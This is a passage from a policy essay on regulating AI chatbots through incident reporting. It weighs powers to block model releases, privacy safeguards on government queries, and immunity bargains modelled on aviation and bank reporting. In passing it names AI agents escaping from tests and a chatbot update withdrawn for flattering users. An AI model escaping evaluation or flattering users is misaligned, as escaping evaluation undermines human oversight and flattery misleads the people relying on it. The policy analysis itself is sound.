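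The proposals differ most over who may order a change. Gailmard and colleagues note that FDA, NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission already have powers over unsafe or deceptive products, and propose using incident reports to find the gaps in those powers. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or delay the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Quartz. The framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 is weaker. It would require a government body to evaluate a model before release but wouldn't let that body stop the release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

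A power to block a release would do little for the families in the invented case, since the chatbot is already on sale and its fault isn't catastrophic in Anthropic's sense. They need a regulator with something like FDA's power over labels, which could order a better filter or the return of the previous version within a fixed time. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering update shows that a developer can make such a change quickly.

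### Surveillance and trade secrets

Stein and Dunlop (2024), who want more monitoring, also warn in *Safe beyond sale* that political freedom suffers when governments scan people's conversations with AI, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. They compare the extreme case to the much-criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones, and suggest monitoring consumer products less than industrial ones. But the harms that chatbot companies have most often had to answer for in court happen in consumer products.

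The best reply is that a regulator doesn't need the conversations. Bommasani and colleagues note that most of the information they want from developers, with the exception of detailed usage data, contains nothing personal. In the hypothetical query, the government receives two counts and two totals. The developer already scans the same conversations for misuse, so the query adds little to what the company knows about anyone.

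Totals can still be dangerous if the government may request a count of anything. A program that counts suicidal replies could, with a few changes, count the people in one town who criticise the president or ask about abortion. Safeguards therefore have to limit what the government may request as well as what it receives. A law could confine queries to listed kinds of harm, require the regulator to publish each program, set a minimum size for any group it reports on, and require a judge's permission before anyone reads a conversation. An auditor checking a detector has to read some conversations, and no technique completely removes that loss of privacy.

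Companies can also object that the figures would help their competitors. Stein and colleagues agree that figures on use by industry or region could reveal gaps in the market. Bommasani and colleagues answer that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive information to the government alone. But Stein and colleagues also cite research on other industries where governments promised full confidentiality and commercial interests came into conflict with public safety. A fair compromise might be to keep the detector's design secret and publish the rates, except where revealing a weakness would help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

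American companies may also argue that compulsory disclosure violates their freedom of speech. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome to produce. A count of users surely qualifies, but companies could more easily contest a count of "harmful" replies, which is another reason to define that category narrowly.

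### Too many reports, and the company that looks hardest

A regulator can receive more reports than it can review. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing compulsory reports of cyberattacks, although they think the benefits are probably much larger. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could generate far more reports than that agency will see. Keeping the compulsory tier narrow helps, as does asking for totals instead of individual cases. Experience with VAERS suggests that staff don't have to resolve every report from the public if they can tell when one kind is becoming unusually common.

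Stein and colleagues identify a subtler danger, which is that a company may detect less misuse if it has to report what it detects. Take two invented companies with equal numbers of users:

Company A: 1,000 harmful replies × 90% detected = 900 reported

Company B: 1,500 harmful replies × 30% detected = 450 reported

Company B looks twice as safe as Company A, although its product gave 50% more harmful replies. Publishing each detector's error rate beside the count would correct this impression, but companies would still have a reason not to look for harmful replies if every case they reported could lead to a fine. Gailmard and colleagues therefore propose protecting companies that report promptly and openly from punitive enforcement, unless they were wilfully negligent.

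Aviation has long used this kind of bargain. Pilots and others can report near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA has no power to punish anyone and removes names before it releases a report. People who report are also immune from some FAA penalties, such as licence suspension. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

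Sharing flight data is a closer parallel to AI, because the airline holds the fullest record and analyses it itself. In a Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme, an airline checks recordings of ordinary flights for problems such as approaches that are too fast or too steep, and gives the FAA aggregate results. Section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Another programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, pools data from many airlines with identifying details removed, so analysts can find a hazard at an airport that no single airline would have noticed.

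Offering immunity in exchange for reports suits aviation partly because every airline suffers when passengers become afraid to fly. Bommasani and colleagues say that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. AI agents escaping from tests may be such a risk. Emotional dependence may not be, because a company can profit from a lonely person who can't stop talking to its chatbot, and immunity gives it little reason to reveal how many such customers it has.

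For harms like that, the rules on suspicious bank transactions, which Strauss and colleagues also cite, are a better model. A bank must report suspicious transactions and can face penalties if it doesn't, but the law shields it from civil suits over reports made in good faith. An AI law could copy these rules without shielding the company from liability for the harm itself, so a family could still sue over a dangerous reply even if the company had counted it correctly.

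### Large firms and small agencies

Critics suspect that large companies support regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support has brought accusations of "regulatory capture". The usual answer is a threshold that exempts smaller developers. Quartz reports that Anthropic's framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

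Those thresholds would spare most start-ups, but they are the wrong measure of potential harm to users. A small firm can build a companion app on somebody else's model and acquire millions of lonely customers without training anything. The number of users is a better test for duties to report on use. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it, and Bommasani and colleagues mention it as an alternative to computing power. Answering a query should also cost less if companies keep their logs in a common format. Strauss and colleagues say several commercial monitoring tools have already converged on similar formats.

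The lack of staff may be the hardest objection to answer. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a 2024 budget of $10 million, according to Gailmard and colleagues. Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, 400 times as much. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

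Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a reporting system doesn't require massive spending or a new agency, because governments can start small and work with partners. Drug safety offers some support for this. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership in which academics worked with regulators from 1998 and identified some dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants sooner than FDA did alone. Universities can analyse data, but they can't order a company to hand over data or change its product, so the regulator still needs some expert staff of its own. A compulsory levy on developers could pay for those staff. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, but that risk should be smaller if the company can't choose who does the monitoring.

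The task is also more manageable because there are only about five leading developers. With so few, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Legislators could also reverse the rule on missed deadlines, so that developers must wait for CAISI to finish before releasing a product. An understaffed agency would then delay harmless products as well as dangerous ones, which would give the companies a reason to want it properly funded.
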